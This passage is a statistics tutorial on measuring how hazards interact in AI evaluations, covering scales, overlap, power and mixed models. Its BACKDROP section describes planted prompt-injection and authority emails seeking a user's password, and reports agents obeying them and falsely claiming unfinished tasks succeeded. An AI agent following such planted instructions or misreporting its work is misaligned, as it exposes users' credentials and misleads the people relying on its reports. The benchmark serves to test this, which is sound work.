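If one factor reverses the effect of another, the lines in the plot may cross, but this can depend on which factor is on the horizontal axis. In one seed of Liu's experiment, adding reflection to an agent with tools lowered the score of a small Llama model from 0.284 to 0.212 and raised that of a larger one from 0.369 to 0.441. The changes of −0.072 and +0.072 cancel, so the average effect of reflection is zero. With reflection on the horizontal axis, one line falls and the other rises, but they never meet. The lines do cross with model size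 on that axis, so it is worth drawing the plot both ways.

### Names for combined losses

Researchers use many words for interactions, and most are easy to misread when the outcome is a loss. The table shows possible results of combining failed sensors, which alone cause a loss of 5 points, with noise, which alone causes a loss of 10. The first row is the result from the invented example, and the others are alternatives.

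| Accuracy with both (%) | Interaction | Meaning | Usual names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −25 | The joint loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses | Super-additive, synergistic |
| 75 | 0 | The losses add up | Additive |
| 78 | +3 | The joint loss exceeds either separate loss but not their sum | Sub-additive, antagonistic |
| 80 | +5 | Failed sensors cost nothing extra once there is noise | Masking |
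| 87 | +12 | The joint loss is smaller than either separate loss | Antagonistic, impact nullification |

"Masking" has a long history in genetics. Poelwijk and colleagues trace the idea of interacting genes to William Bateson, who described one mutation hiding the effect of variation elsewhere. "Impact nullification" comes from research on people under several kinds of stress. *Understanding stressors in combination* uses it for a joint impact smaller than the individual ones. Neither term means that the system has recovered. In the masking row, the classifier is still 10 points worse than its clean baseline, and an engineer who removed the noise would find that the sensors had also failed.

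The sign of the interaction depends on what the tester measures. For the actual classifier, the error rates are 10% in the clean scenario, 15% with failed sensors, 20% with noise and 50% with both. The interaction in errors is 50 − 15 − 20 + 10 = +25, while in accuracy it is −25. If the tester compares losses, the sign also depends on the order of subtraction. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the joint loss from the sum of the separate losses, so a negative score means super-additive damage. For the classifier this gives 5 + 10 − 40 = −25, the same sign as for accuracy.

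Liu and colleagues gave language models test questions containing typing errors, grammar altered to resemble a learner's English, or both. On questions with fixed answers, the combined losses were mostly additive or sub-additive. But the models generally did worse with both changes than with either alone, so a sub-additive combination can still be the worst scenario in a test.

"Synergistic" and "antagonistic" are harder to apply consistently when one factor helps and the other harms. Piggott, Townsend and Matthaei (2015), in *Reconceptualizing synergism and antagonism among multiple stressors*, give the example of leaves decaying in a stream. Added nutrients speed up decay and sediment slows it down, but together they speed it up more than nutrients alone. Under a common rule that reserves "synergy" for results more negative than the additive prediction, this is synergy if ecologists record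 the leaf mass remaining and antagonism if they record the rate of loss. When Piggott and colleagues used a different rule to reclassify 170 marine and coastal studies that other ecologists had already classified, the share of synergistic results fell from 36% to 31% and the share of antagonistic ones rose from 38% to 43%.

A plain description avoids most of these problems. For example, "with both hazards, accuracy was 25 points lower than expected from the separate losses" gives the outcome, the direction and the comparison.

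### The gap from the additive prediction

With three or more hazards, "interaction" can also mean the whole gap between the actual result and the additive prediction. For ABC in the invented example, the gap is 64 − 69 = −5. It contains the interactions of all three pairs as well as the three-way interaction, measured from the clean baseline:

−25 + 0 + 0 + 20 = −5.

The gap and the three-way interaction have opposite signs, so a tester who confused the two would conclude that the third hazard made the interaction worse, when it removed most of the damage.

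Tekin, White and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence and patterns of higher-order drug interactions in Escherichia coli*, call the gap the *net* interaction and the part that needs every component the *emergent* interaction. They grew bacteria in combinations of up to five antibiotics, including 1,512 combinations of three and 13,608 of five. As the number of drugs increased, net interactions more often made the combination stronger than predicted, while emergent interactions more often made it weaker. Combinations with net synergy seldom had emergent synergy. Their formulas multiply growth rates instead of adding losses, and Chitra, Arnold and Raphael (2025), in *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis*, show that such choices can reverse the sign of an emergent interaction. The distinction between net and emergent interactions is useful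 on any scale, and *High-throughput characterization of bacterial responses to complex mixtures of chemical pollutants* applies it to pollution.

### Format, persona and urgency in code prompts

Jadhav and colleagues' experiment on code-writing prompts shows why the difference matters. They varied three parts of the prompt, each with three versions. They asked for plain code, JSON or XML (another structured text format). They gave the model no persona, the persona of a generic developer, or that of a senior developer with 15 years' experience. They also either left out urgent language, asked the model to be thorough, or warned it that a live system had failed and jobs were at risk. Each of the five OpenAI models wrote one program per problem for each of the 27 combinations. A program passed if it met all the tests for its problem, about 764 on average.

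Eight of the 27 combinations contain a format, a persona and urgency. For each one, Jadhav and colleagues predicted the pass rate by adding the change that each constraint caused alone to the plain prompt's pass rate. They call the gap between the actual and predicted pass rates the "three-way interaction".

| Model | Plain prompt (%) | Lowest and highest of 27 (%) | Average gap (points) | Gaps below −2 points |
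|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.8 | 70.1–84.8 | −7.6 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-4o | 79.3 | 75.0–87.8 | −4.2 | 5 of 8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 87.2 | 83.5–90.2 | +1.7 | 0 of 8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6 | 84.8–90.9 | +1.3 | 2 of 8 |

Jadhav and colleagues left the fifth model, o3-mini, out of this analysis because single constraints raised its score so far that combinations had little room to improve it. The largest gap was for GPT-4o-mini with JSON, the senior persona and moderate urgency, which had a predicted pass rate of 85.4% and an actual rate of 73.2%. They conclude that constraints cause "super-additive degradation" in the GPT-4o family, and that this vulnerability depends on model family rather than model size.

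The gap, however, includes the interactions of all three pairs. The published percentages for GPT-4o-mini are detailed enough to separate the gap into its parts, averaged over the levels of each constraint. The interaction between format and urgency is about −10 points. Each of the other two pairs contributes about +1, and the true three-way interaction is about 0. The average gap of −7.6 therefore comes almost entirely from format and urgency.

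The same percentages give these pass rates for that pair, averaged over the three personas:

| | No urgency (%) | Moderate or extreme urgency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain code | 71.7 | 81.3 |
| JSON or XML | 79.0 | 78.6 |

Either constraint on its own raised the pass rate by 7 to 10 points, and adding the other brought no further gain. The gains did not add together, but the model did no worse than with a plain prompt, so "degradation" is a misleading word for this. The eight combinations with all three constraints averaged a 78.4% pass rate, compared with 73.8% for the plain prompt. The best of the 27 prompts had all three constraints (XML, the senior persona and extreme urgency), and the worst had only the generic persona. In the terms of Piggott and colleagues, the interaction would be a positive antagonism, meaning a joint effect less positive than predicted.

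Jadhav and colleagues also use "main effect" to mean both the change that a constraint causes alone and its average effect over all settings. For JSON, the two effects have opposite signs. Adding JSON to the plain prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's pass rate from 73.8% to 79.3%, but averaged over all personas and degrees of urgency, the pass rate was 75.4% with JSON and 78.1% with plain code. The choice of definition also changes what "additive" means. Starting from the overall average of 78.5% and adding the average effects of JSON, the senior persona and moderate urgency gives a prediction of 74.9%. The pass rate for that prompt is then 1.7 points below the prediction instead of 12.2.

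The eight gaps share another weakness, which is clear from the formula for each one:

gap = all three − format alone − persona alone − urgency alone + 2 × plain prompt.

The plain prompt's score counts twice in each gap because the tester subtracts it in each of the three separate effects and adds it back only once in the prediction. GPT-4o-mini passed 121 of the 164 problems with that prompt, with one attempt at each. One more pass would have raised all eight gaps by 2/164, or 1.2 points, and six more would have raised them by 7.3 points, almost erasing the average gap of −7.6. Because the eight negative gaps share this baseline, they are not independent confirmations, and a slightly unlucky baseline score could have produced much of the pattern.

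The evidence for the interaction of format and urgency is somewhat stronger. The interaction is also about −10 points among the prompts with a persona, and that calculation doesn't use the plain prompt. But it does depend on the low scores of the two prompts with only a persona, which passed 115 and 117 problems. Repeating the plain prompt and these two a few times would be an easy way to check the result.

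Jadhav and colleagues suggest using XML instead of JSON because the gaps for GPT-4o-mini averaged −4.6 points with XML and −10.7 with JSON. For GPT-4o, the average gap was larger with XML, at −7.3 points against −1.1 with JSON. XML still gave GPT-4o the higher average pass rate in those combinations, 86.0% against 83.1%, so a developer who chose the format with the smaller interaction would have picked the worse prompt. Comparing the pass rates themselves is a better way to choose between settings.

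## When does an apparent interaction come from the scale of measurement?

The interactions calculated so far are differences in percentage points. A tester who compares ratios or odds instead can reach the opposite conclusion from the same results. Suppose an agent passes 90% of its tasks with no faults, 80% when its tools respond slowly, 70% when they return errors, and 55% with both hazards. Whether 55% is worse than expected depends on how the tester predicts the joint result.

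### Three predictions from the same results

The additive prediction subtracts both losses from the clean baseline, which gives 90 − 10 − 20 = 60%.

The tester could also ask what share of the successes survives each hazard. Slow responses leave 80/90 of them and errors leave 70/90. If errors spare the same share of tasks whether or not responses are slow, the prediction is

90 × (80/90) × (70/90) = 62.2%.

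This rule is called Bliss independence. Shyamal and colleagues list it among the common models of treatments that do not interact, along with Loewe additivity, which compares doses instead of effects. Under Loewe's rule, a treatment never interacts with a further dose of itself, so the two doses of noise that seemed to make each other worse in the earlier example would not count as an interaction.

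The third prediction uses odds, which are passes divided by failures. A pass rate of 90% has odds of 9, 80% has odds of 4, and 70% has odds of 2.33. Slow responses therefore divide the odds by 2.25, and errors divide them by 3.86. Dividing 9 by both numbers gives odds of 1.04, or a pass rate of 50.9%. Logistic regression, the usual statistical model for pass-or-fail outcomes, adds effects on the logarithm of the odds, which is equivalent to multiplying or dividing the odds. A tester who uses it is looking for interactions on this scale, perhaps without having chosen it.

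| Rule | Predicted pass rate (%) | How 55% compares |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the losses | 60.0 | 5.0 points worse |
| Multiply the surviving shares | 62.2 | 7.2 points worse |
| Combine the changes in odds | 50.9 | 4.1 points better |

"Multiplicative" is also ambiguous, because the tester could multiply error rates instead of pass rates. Suppose slow responses double the error rate from 10% to 20%, and tool errors triple it to 30%. If these effects multiply, both faults together would raise the error rate sixfold to 60%, for a pass rate of 40%. Odds avoid this ambiguity because the odds of failing are the reciprocal of the odds of passing, so multiplying either gives the same prediction.

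Two hazards that both do harm must interact on at least one scale. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, explain that if two factors both affect an outcome and their effects add exactly, their ratios cannot also multiply exactly. They therefore consider it "relatively uninteresting" to report an interaction on some unspecified scale. In the invented classifier, failed sensors and shifted inputs don't interact in percentage points, since accuracy with both is 79%, as adding their separate effects predicts. Multiplying their odds ratios predicts 76.8%, so on the odds scale the two hazards together seem slightly less harmful than expected.

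Some results depend much less on the choice of rule. For failed sensors and noise, the three rules predict 75.0%, 75.6% and 71.6%, all well above the actual accuracy of 50%.

### Floors and ceilings

A pass rate can't fall below zero. If two hazards each lower the pass rate by 50 points from a baseline of 90%, the additive prediction for both together is −10%, so the actual result has to be at least 10 points better than predicted. The tester might conclude that the hazards weaken each other, when the difference comes only from the lower limit of the scale. On a multiple-choice test with four options, that limit is about 25%, because a model that guesses will still get about a quarter of the answers right.

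Ceilings cause the same problem for changes that help, which is why Jadhav and colleagues left o3-mini out of their analysis of code prompts.

Odds have no floor or ceiling of this kind, because the scale stretches out near 0% and 100%. A fall from 99% to 98% roughly halves the odds, as does a fall from 60% to 43%. Small differences near the top of the range therefore count for much more on the odds scale than in percentage points.

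In Liu and colleagues' study of altered test questions, GPT-5.2 scored 96.8% on clean school mathematics problems and 91.0% on versions with severe typing errors. It scored 71.7% when software rewrote the questions in a style meant to imitate Arabic speakers learning English, and 64.6% with both changes. Subtracting both losses from the clean score gives a prediction of 65.9%, and multiplying the proportions of the score retained gives 67.4%. The actual score is slightly below both predictions, but almost 19 points above the 45.9% predicted by multiplying the odds ratios.

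The two scales disagree because the baseline is high. Typing errors alone lowered accuracy by 5.8 points but cut the odds of a correct answer by two thirds, from about 30 to 10. On the rewritten questions, they lowered accuracy by 7.1 points but cut the odds by less than a third, from 2.5 to 1.8. A tester could accurately report that typing errors did slightly more damage to the rewritten questions, measured in points, or much less, measured in odds.

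For this reason, Liu and colleagues treat their interaction scores as descriptions and draw no conclusions from them about how the models work. Part of the loss may come from questions that were too damaged for anyone to answer correctly. Across the six benchmarks, human raters judged that only 68 of 96 sampled questions with both changes and severe typing errors kept their meaning and key information.

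### Interactions that a change of scale can remove

Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call an interaction *removable* if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) demonstrates this with 1,000 simulated observations in which the logarithm of the outcome is the sum of two variables and random noise. The interaction between the variables is significant when the raw outcome is analyzed, but after taking logarithms the estimate is −0.018, well within the range expected from chance.

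Removable interactions matter when the tester wants to draw conclusions about something that the score measures only indirectly. Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025) give an example from memory research in *Discourse on measurement*. After a longer delay, recall falls by 16 percentage points among people who learned a list of words well and by 30 points among those who learned it less well. This difference in recall may not mean that good learning slows forgetting. The delay could remove the same amount of "memory strength" from both groups if recall depends on strength through an S-shaped curve, which is flatter near the top.

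The same could happen inside a classifier. Suppose noise and failed sensors each reduce the evidence for the right answer by a fixed amount. The first reduction leaves most cases with more evidence than they need, so accuracy hardly changes. A second reduction of the same size leaves many cases with too little, so accuracy collapses, even though neither hazard changes the other's effect on the evidence.

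The prediction also depends on the exact shape of the curve. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* compares the log-odds curve with a similar one called the probit, based on the bell-shaped normal distribution. For the agent with slow and faulty tools, the probit predicts 53.4%, while the log-odds curve predicts 50.9%.

In a *reversal*, a hazard lowers the score in one condition and raises it in another. No increasing transformation of the score can remove a reversal, because such a transformation keeps scores in the same order. The reversal in the effect of shifted inputs on the classifier will therefore appear on any scale that ranks higher accuracy above lower.

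According to *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times*, a transformation can remove any interaction in which the lines on the plot do not cross. The tester has to check for crossings with each hazard in turn on the horizontal axis.

With two hazards at two levels each, you can also check whether a hazard's effect reverses by comparing its main effect with the interaction in Yates's halved form. The halved interaction can be larger than the main effect only if the hazard's two simple effects have opposite signs. If it is smaller than both main effects, neither hazard's effect reverses, and some change of scale will remove the interaction. *Buy three but get only two* states the general rule that the smallest of the three effects in such a table is always uninterpretable, meaning it might exist only because of the scale.

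For the agent, the main effects are −12.5 and −22.5 points and the halved interaction is −2.5, so the interaction is removable. The classifier's interaction between failed sensors and noise is also removable, since the corresponding numbers on normal inputs are −17.5, −22.5 and −12.5. But removing it would require a scale on which a fall from 90% to 85% is as large as a fall from 80% to 50%, and it is hard to think of a reason to measure accuracy that way. Berrington de González and Cox warn against using a scale that is hard to interpret for the sake of simplicity. They also point out that counting only reversals as interactions would overlook important ones.

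### Choosing a scale

Percentage points are the right scale for deciding where a repair will prevent the most failures. Suppose that half of an organisation's agents have tools that return errors, and that engineers can fix slow responses for only one group at first. The repair raises the pass rate from 80% to 90% in the group without errors and from 55% to 70% in the group with them. The engineers should start with the group that has errors, where they gain 15 points instead of 10. If they compared odds, they would choose the wrong group, because the repair multiplies the odds of passing by 2.25 without errors and by only 1.91 with them.

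VanderWeele and Knol make this argument with figures on lung cancer:

| | No asbestos exposure | Asbestos exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 0.11% | 0.67% |
| Smokers | 0.95% | 4.50% |

Asbestos adds 3.55 percentage points to a smoker's risk and 0.56 points to a non-smoker's, so removing it from smokers' homes first would save more lives. Measured by ratios, asbestos seems slightly less harmful to smokers, because it multiplies their risk by about 5 and non-smokers' risk by about 6.

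Multiplying survival shares suits hazards that act at separate stages. For example, one hazard might disrupt an agent's search for a product and another the payment that follows. Only tasks that survive the search can fail at the payment, so each hazard should remove a share of the tasks that remain. *Annual Research Review*, a paper on developmental disorders, recommends multiplication for similar reasons when an early risk factor makes some children vulnerable and a later one acts on that group. A result that differs from the multiplied prediction suggests that the stages are connected or that the same tasks are fragile at both.

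Odds are useful for comparing systems with very different baselines and for modelling a hidden quantity such as the strength of evidence. They are a poor guide to consequences, because the same change in odds can mean one extra failure per hundred cases or seventeen extra failures per hundred, depending on the baseline.

The tester should choose the scale before seeing the results. Otherwise it is easy to pick whichever scale gives the more interesting answer. VanderWeele and Knol recommend examining both differences and ratios.

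### Overlap between hazards

Even on a suitable scale, a joint loss may be smaller than predicted only because the hazards break the same tasks. Suppose a system passes all 100 tasks when clean, and each of two hazards breaks 40 of them. If both break the same 40, the two together may still break only 40.

| Tasks that the two hazards break | Pass rate with both (%) | Matching prediction |
|---|---|---|
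| Entirely different | 20 | Subtract the losses |
| Unrelated | 36 | Multiply the surviving shares |
| The same | 60 | Lowest single-hazard rate |

In every row, a task fails with both hazards exactly when at least one of them would break it alone, so neither hazard changes the other's ability to break a task. The pass rates differ because a task that has already failed can't fail again. A tester who only subtracts losses will count this *overlap* as an interaction.

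The middle row is a less natural default than it looks, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks are hard, and each hazard breaks 10% of the easy tasks and 70% of the hard ones. Each hazard still breaks 40% overall. If the two hazards act independently within each group, 81% of the easy tasks and 9% of the hard ones pass with both present, so the overall pass rate is 45% instead of 36%.

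*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) measured a related effect in language models that had to reason about their teammates in the card game Hanabi. Several copies of a model were often wrong about the same teammate. A statistical model containing only each teammate's difficulty and each language model's accuracy predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent.

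Overlap also affects repairs. If two hazards each break the same 40 tasks, those tasks recover only when both hazards are removed.

The tester can detect a stronger kind of interaction by calculating which joint pass rates could result from overlap between the tasks each hazard breaks. For the agent with slow and faulty tools, we can assume that hazards never fix a task that fails without them. Slow responses then break 10 tasks in 100 and errors break 20. If these are all different tasks, 60 still pass, and if the smaller set lies entirely within the larger, 70 pass. Overlap alone can therefore explain any joint pass rate from 60% to 70%. At 55%, at least 5 tasks in 100 must fail only when the hazards occur together. Above 70%, one hazard would have to prevent failures that the other causes alone.

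The odds prediction of 50.9% is below this range. It implies that each hazard uses up part of a safety margin, so some tasks succeed under either hazard alone but fail under both. A result of 55% can therefore be higher than the odds prediction and still include failures that neither hazard causes alone.

### BACKDROP: four hazards, alone and together

Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, present BACKDROP, a benchmark on which overlap and interaction are both plausible explanations. They took 618 tasks from AppWorld, a simulated set of nine everyday apps, and planted four hazards in the agent's surroundings. In one task, the user asks the agent to change the password for a payment service:

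| Hazard | Example | Mean pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | The original task | 69.5 |
| Authority | Someone close to the user emails to suggest a different password | 37.7 |
| Injection | An email made to look like the payment service's asks for the new password | 62.8 |
| Boundary | A friend asks for the password by text, although the task doesn't involve texting | 53.6 |
| Fault | The password change returns an error that doesn't show whether it took effect | 56.6 |
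| All four | All of the above | 31.3 |

The agents had instructions to do only what the user explicitly asked. Each task had a clean version, a version for each hazard that fit it, and a version with all of its hazards together, which made 3,678 variants across all tasks. Lia and Dipta tested 16 models, running 13 of them four times on every variant and the other three once, for 202,290 runs.

They report that the strongest models lose the most. The five with the highest clean pass rates fall from 92.9% to 46.3%, a loss of 46.7 percentage points, while the five with the lowest lose 24.5 points. This comparison also depends on the scale. The weakest five start at an average of 44.0%, so they could not have lost 46.7 points. As a share of their clean pass rate, they lose more than the strongest five, 56% compared with 50%.

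The four single-hazard losses add up to 67.3 points on average, but the joint loss is 38.2 points. Much of this difference arises because a pass rate cannot fall below zero. For six of the 16 models, the single losses add up to more than the clean pass rate. GPT-5.6 sol, for example, passes 92.5% of clean tasks and has single losses totalling 125.5 points, so an additive model predicts a pass rate of −33%.

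Multiplying the surviving shares avoids impossible predictions, but its predictions are still too low. Lia and Dipta calculate that the average joint pass rate would be 21.4% if each hazard removed successes independently of the others. The actual average is 31.3%, and all 16 models exceed their own predicted rates. When all the hazards do harm, multiplication always predicts a higher pass rate than subtracting losses or combining odds. All 16 models therefore exceed all three predictions, so the result is the same on any of these scales.

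Lia and Dipta suggest that the hazards often break the same tasks. This is plausible, and such overlap alone could explain the joint pass rate for 12 of the models, but not for four others. If a task failed under all the hazards together exactly when at least one of them breaks it alone, the joint pass rate couldn't exceed the lowest single-hazard pass rate, as it does for these four models. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, passes 45.6% of tasks with the authority hazard alone and 56.0% with all four hazards.

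Differences between the sets of tasks could produce a gap like this. Only 591 of the 618 tasks have all four hazards, and 15 have no authority hazard. If Fable 5.1 passed all 15 of those in the joint scenario, its joint pass rate on the other 603 would be 54.9%, still well above 45.6%. The table gives this worst case for each of the four models, along with the largest standard error that random variation between runs could produce in the difference.

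| Model | Lowest rate with one hazard (%) | Rate with all four (%) | Worst case on the same tasks (%) | Largest standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45.6 (authority) | 56.0 | 54.9 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 35.4 (authority) | 45.8 | 44.5 | 1.4 |
| GPT-6 astra | 65.2 (boundary) | 72.5 | 72.4 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24.9 (authority) | 27.5 | 25.7 | 2.5 |

The result for Gemini 3.8 Flash could easily be chance. The other three results are hard to explain unless some hazards reduce the damage from others. The evidence is strongest for Claude Opus 5, which ran four times on each variant and is at least 9 points above the limit.

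The agents' behaviour also supports this. When Fable 5.1 read the message from the other person, it followed the instruction in 56% of runs if the message was the only hazard and in 37% if all four hazards were present. The rate fell from 64% to 44% for Opus 5 and from 29% to 20% for GPT-6 astra. These agents read the message about equally often in both scenarios, so exposure doesn't explain the difference. For the eight models with the lowest clean pass rates, the rate of following the instruction changed by less than 3 percentage points. Perhaps the stronger models are more likely to treat a request as suspicious when they encounter several odd ones, but the experiment doesn't test this.

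GPT-5.6 sol also followed the message less often when all four hazards were present (57% instead of 68.5%). Its joint pass rate of 29.5% is still below its lowest single-hazard rate of 32.8%, so a joint pass rate within the limits of overlap doesn't rule out an interaction.

Combining hazards may also cause new failures. Lia and Dipta checked each run for seven kinds of failure, such as obeying someone other than the user or claiming success on an unfinished task. Of the failures they flagged in joint runs, 18.9% appeared in none of the matching single-hazard runs, and 21.1% appeared in more than one. They count the 18.9% as interactions but call this figure an upper bound.

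The count is likely to be too high because agents behave differently from one attempt to the next. Opus 5 passed 45.8% of its joint attempts but solved 61.2% of the tasks at least once in four attempts. Lia and Dipta paired each joint run with the single-hazard runs that had the same attempt number. Suppose an agent obeys the other person's message in half of its runs on some task, whatever other hazards are present. In half of the joint runs where it fails this way, it won't fail in the matching authority-only run, and the method will count an interaction that doesn't exist. Comparing failure rates over many attempts at each task would avoid this.

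Testers also can't tell from this design which hazards affect one another. Four hazards, each absent or present, make 16 combinations, and BACKDROP includes six of them: the clean version, the four single hazards and all four together. It omits all six pairs and all four triples. One pair might add damage while another prevents more than that amount, and the test would show only the net result. To find out what weakens the authority hazard, a tester could begin by pairing it with each of the other three.

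## How can a real interaction be told from noise?

An estimated interaction combines the random errors of at least four scenarios, so it is less precise than the losses it compares. Even if two hazards do not interact, a tester will usually find a gap of a few points between the actual result and the additive prediction.

### How many runs an interaction needs

Suppose a tester divides *N* independent runs equally among the four scenarios of a test with two hazards, and a single run has variance σ². The average in each scenario has variance σ²/(*N*/4), or 4σ²/*N*. The interaction adds and subtracts four of these averages. Their variances add up whatever the signs, so the interaction has variance

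4 × 4σ²/*N* = 16σ²/*N*.

The variance of a main effect, calculated earlier, is 4σ²/*N*, so its standard error is 2σ/√*N*. The standard error of the interaction is 4σ/√*N*.

Testers often aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level if the effect is as large as they assume. The blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that this requires a true effect 2.8 standard errors from zero. Near a 50% pass rate, σ is 0.5, so a 10-point main effect needs (2.8/0.1)² = 784 runs. A 10-point interaction needs (2 × 2.8/0.1)² = 3,136 runs because its standard error is twice as large. With a third hazard, the three-way interaction combines eight scenarios and its standard error doubles again.

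| Effect | Size (points) | Runs for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect | 10 | 784 |
| Interaction of two hazards | 10 | 3,136 |
| Interaction of two hazards | 5 | 12,544 |
| Three-way interaction | 10 | 12,544 |

The "16 times" in the post's title applies when the interaction is half as large as the main effect. A tester who planned 784 runs to detect a 10-point main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting a 5-point interaction. Estimates that reach significance will average about 17 points, because with so few runs only a large overestimate is significant. A large interaction found in a small test is therefore probably exaggerated.

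Interactions between hazards can also be larger than the main effects, which makes them easier to find. In the invented example, the interaction of failed sensors and noise is −25 points on normal inputs. With 100 different test cases in each of the four scenarios, its standard error is 7.9 points, so it would be clearly distinguishable from noise. With the same number of cases per scenario, the three-way interaction of +20 points would have a standard error of 11.6 points. The tester would need about 265 cases in each of the eight scenarios to detect it with 80% power.

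Demonstrating partial masking takes many more runs than finding the original effect does. If one hazard removes 70% of another's effect, a team that needed 100 runs across two scenarios to find the effect will need about 800 across four to show the reduction, according to a calculation on the research-methods blog Data Colada.

Fisher wrote that factorial experiments measure interactions with the same precision as main effects. This holds because Yates's definition of an interaction includes a factor of one half. Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026), in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*, note that Yates included it partly to make the two equally precise. Halving the interaction also halves its standard error, so it does not reduce the number of runs the test needs.

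### Repeated attempts are not new tasks

These formulas assume that the runs are independent, but repeated attempts at one task are not. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of test questions. Averaging more attempts at each question reduces only the prediction noise.

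With *T* tasks and *K* attempts at each task in every scenario, the average interaction has variance

(τ² + ω²/*K*)/*T*.

Here τ² measures how much the true interaction differs between tasks, and ω² is the random variance of one task's estimated interaction with a single attempt per scenario. Suppose τ is 30 points (0.3) and each attempt has variance 0.15, so that ω² is 4 × 0.15 = 0.6. The same 3,136 runs can then give quite different precision:

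| Tasks | Attempts per task in each scenario | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 784 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 196 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 49 | 16 | 5.1 |

With 49 tasks, even unlimited attempts could not bring the standard error below 4.3 points unless the system will only ever do those 49 tasks. In that case, data noise is irrelevant and the tester needs only repeated attempts.

Using the same tasks in every scenario reduces noise because a difficult task lowers the score in all of them, and subtracting the scores removes most of that shared effect. Wang gives the example of two models that each answer about half of 164 programming questions correctly. Their scores must differ by about 11 points to be significant if the analysis ignores that both models answered the same questions, and by 8 if it compares them question by question. Also averaging many answers to each question lowers the threshold to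 between 2 and 4 points. Wang compared models, but the same argument applies to fault scenarios.

Repeated runs of the same cases can make evidence look stronger than it is, as Xu's study of agent software shows. When responses were lost or delayed, the simplest version of the software repeated an action in 66 of 100 trials and the full version in none. A test that treats the trials as independent gives a *p*-value of about 8 × 10⁻²⁰ after adjustment for multiple comparisons. But the trials used only 12 distinct cases. Compared case by case, the full version did better in eight and tied in four, which gives *p* = 0.008, or about 0.10 after correction for 13 comparisons. Xu chose this second calculation after seeing the results and presents it only as an illustration. The two versions clearly behaved differently on these cases, but 12 cases provide much weaker evidence about new cases than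 100 would.

### A default analysis

For a test of two hazards, the following analysis is simple and works for most kinds of score:

1. Run every task in all four scenarios, with the same number of attempts in each.
2. For each task, average the attempts in each scenario and calculate AB − A − B + clean.
3. Average these task-level interactions over all the tasks.
4. Draw a new set of tasks of the same size at random, allowing repeats, and keep all of a task's results together. Calculate the average interaction again.
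5. Repeat step 4 about 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages form a 95% confidence interval.

Statisticians call steps 4 and 5 a bootstrap. Suppose the invented classifier sees the same 100 cases in all four scenarios, with these results:

| Number of cases | Clean | A | B | AB | Interaction in each case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | right | right | right | right | 0 |
| 25 | right | right | right | wrong | −1 |
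| 5 | right | wrong | right | wrong | 0 |
| 10 | right | right | wrong | wrong | 0 |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0 |

The average is −0.25, or −25 points, with an interval from about −34 to −17. The standard error is 4.3 points, compared with 7.9 for separate cases. The table also shows that the interaction comes from the 25 cases that fail only when both hazards are present. A case that each hazard broke on its own would count as +1 because the hazards' effects overlap.

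If tasks come in families, the tester should resample whole families. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with questions that each appear in several paraphrases, because answers to paraphrases of the same question are not independent. The tester can instead use outlier-resistant regression for outcomes such as response time, where a few extreme runs can dominate an average.

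The bootstrap is less reliable with few tasks. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulated small evaluations and found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly every setting with fewer than 100 items. In one example with 20 items, the standard 95% bootstrap interval contained the true difference only 88% of the time. The simulations tested differences between two conditions, but bootstrap intervals for an average of task-level interactions have the same weakness. With a few dozen tasks, a *t* interval is somewhat wider and safer, though it can also be inaccurate when the results are very skewed.

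### The logistic mixed model

A mixed model estimates the hazards' effects and the differences between tasks together. It is useful when some runs are missing or when the data have several kinds of grouping. For example, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, used one to compare search models on 30 datasets that contained very different numbers of queries. For pass-or-fail results from two hazards, the model is

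log-odds of a pass = β₀ + β₁A + β₂B + β₃AB + *u*₀ + *u*₁A + *u*₂B + *u*₃AB.

A and B have the 0/1 codes used earlier. The β terms describe a typical task. β₀ is its log-odds of passing in clean conditions, β₁ and β₂ are the changes that each hazard causes alone, and β₃ is the interaction. The *u* terms differ from task to task and average zero. A task with a high *u*₀ is easier than most. *u*₁ and *u*₂ describe how far a task's response to each hazard differs from the typical one, and *u*₃ does the same for its interaction. Statisticians call *u*₀ a random intercept and the other three random slopes.

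Many analyses include only the random intercept, which can produce false interactions. Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, simulated experiments with 24 participants and no true interaction. Each participant experienced both levels of one factor but only one level of the other. A test at the 5% level should detect a false interaction in 5% of such experiments.

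| Repeats per participant in each condition | False alarms, intercept only (%) | False alarms, with the random slope (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17 | 6 |
| 8 | 27 | 6 |
| 16 | 40 | 6 |

More repeats made the problem worse because the simpler model counted them as new evidence about the average participant. In a fault-injection test that runs every task through all four scenarios several times, *u*₃ is the essential slope. If the software can't fit the whole model, Barr's results suggest keeping *u*₃ and simplifying the other slopes.

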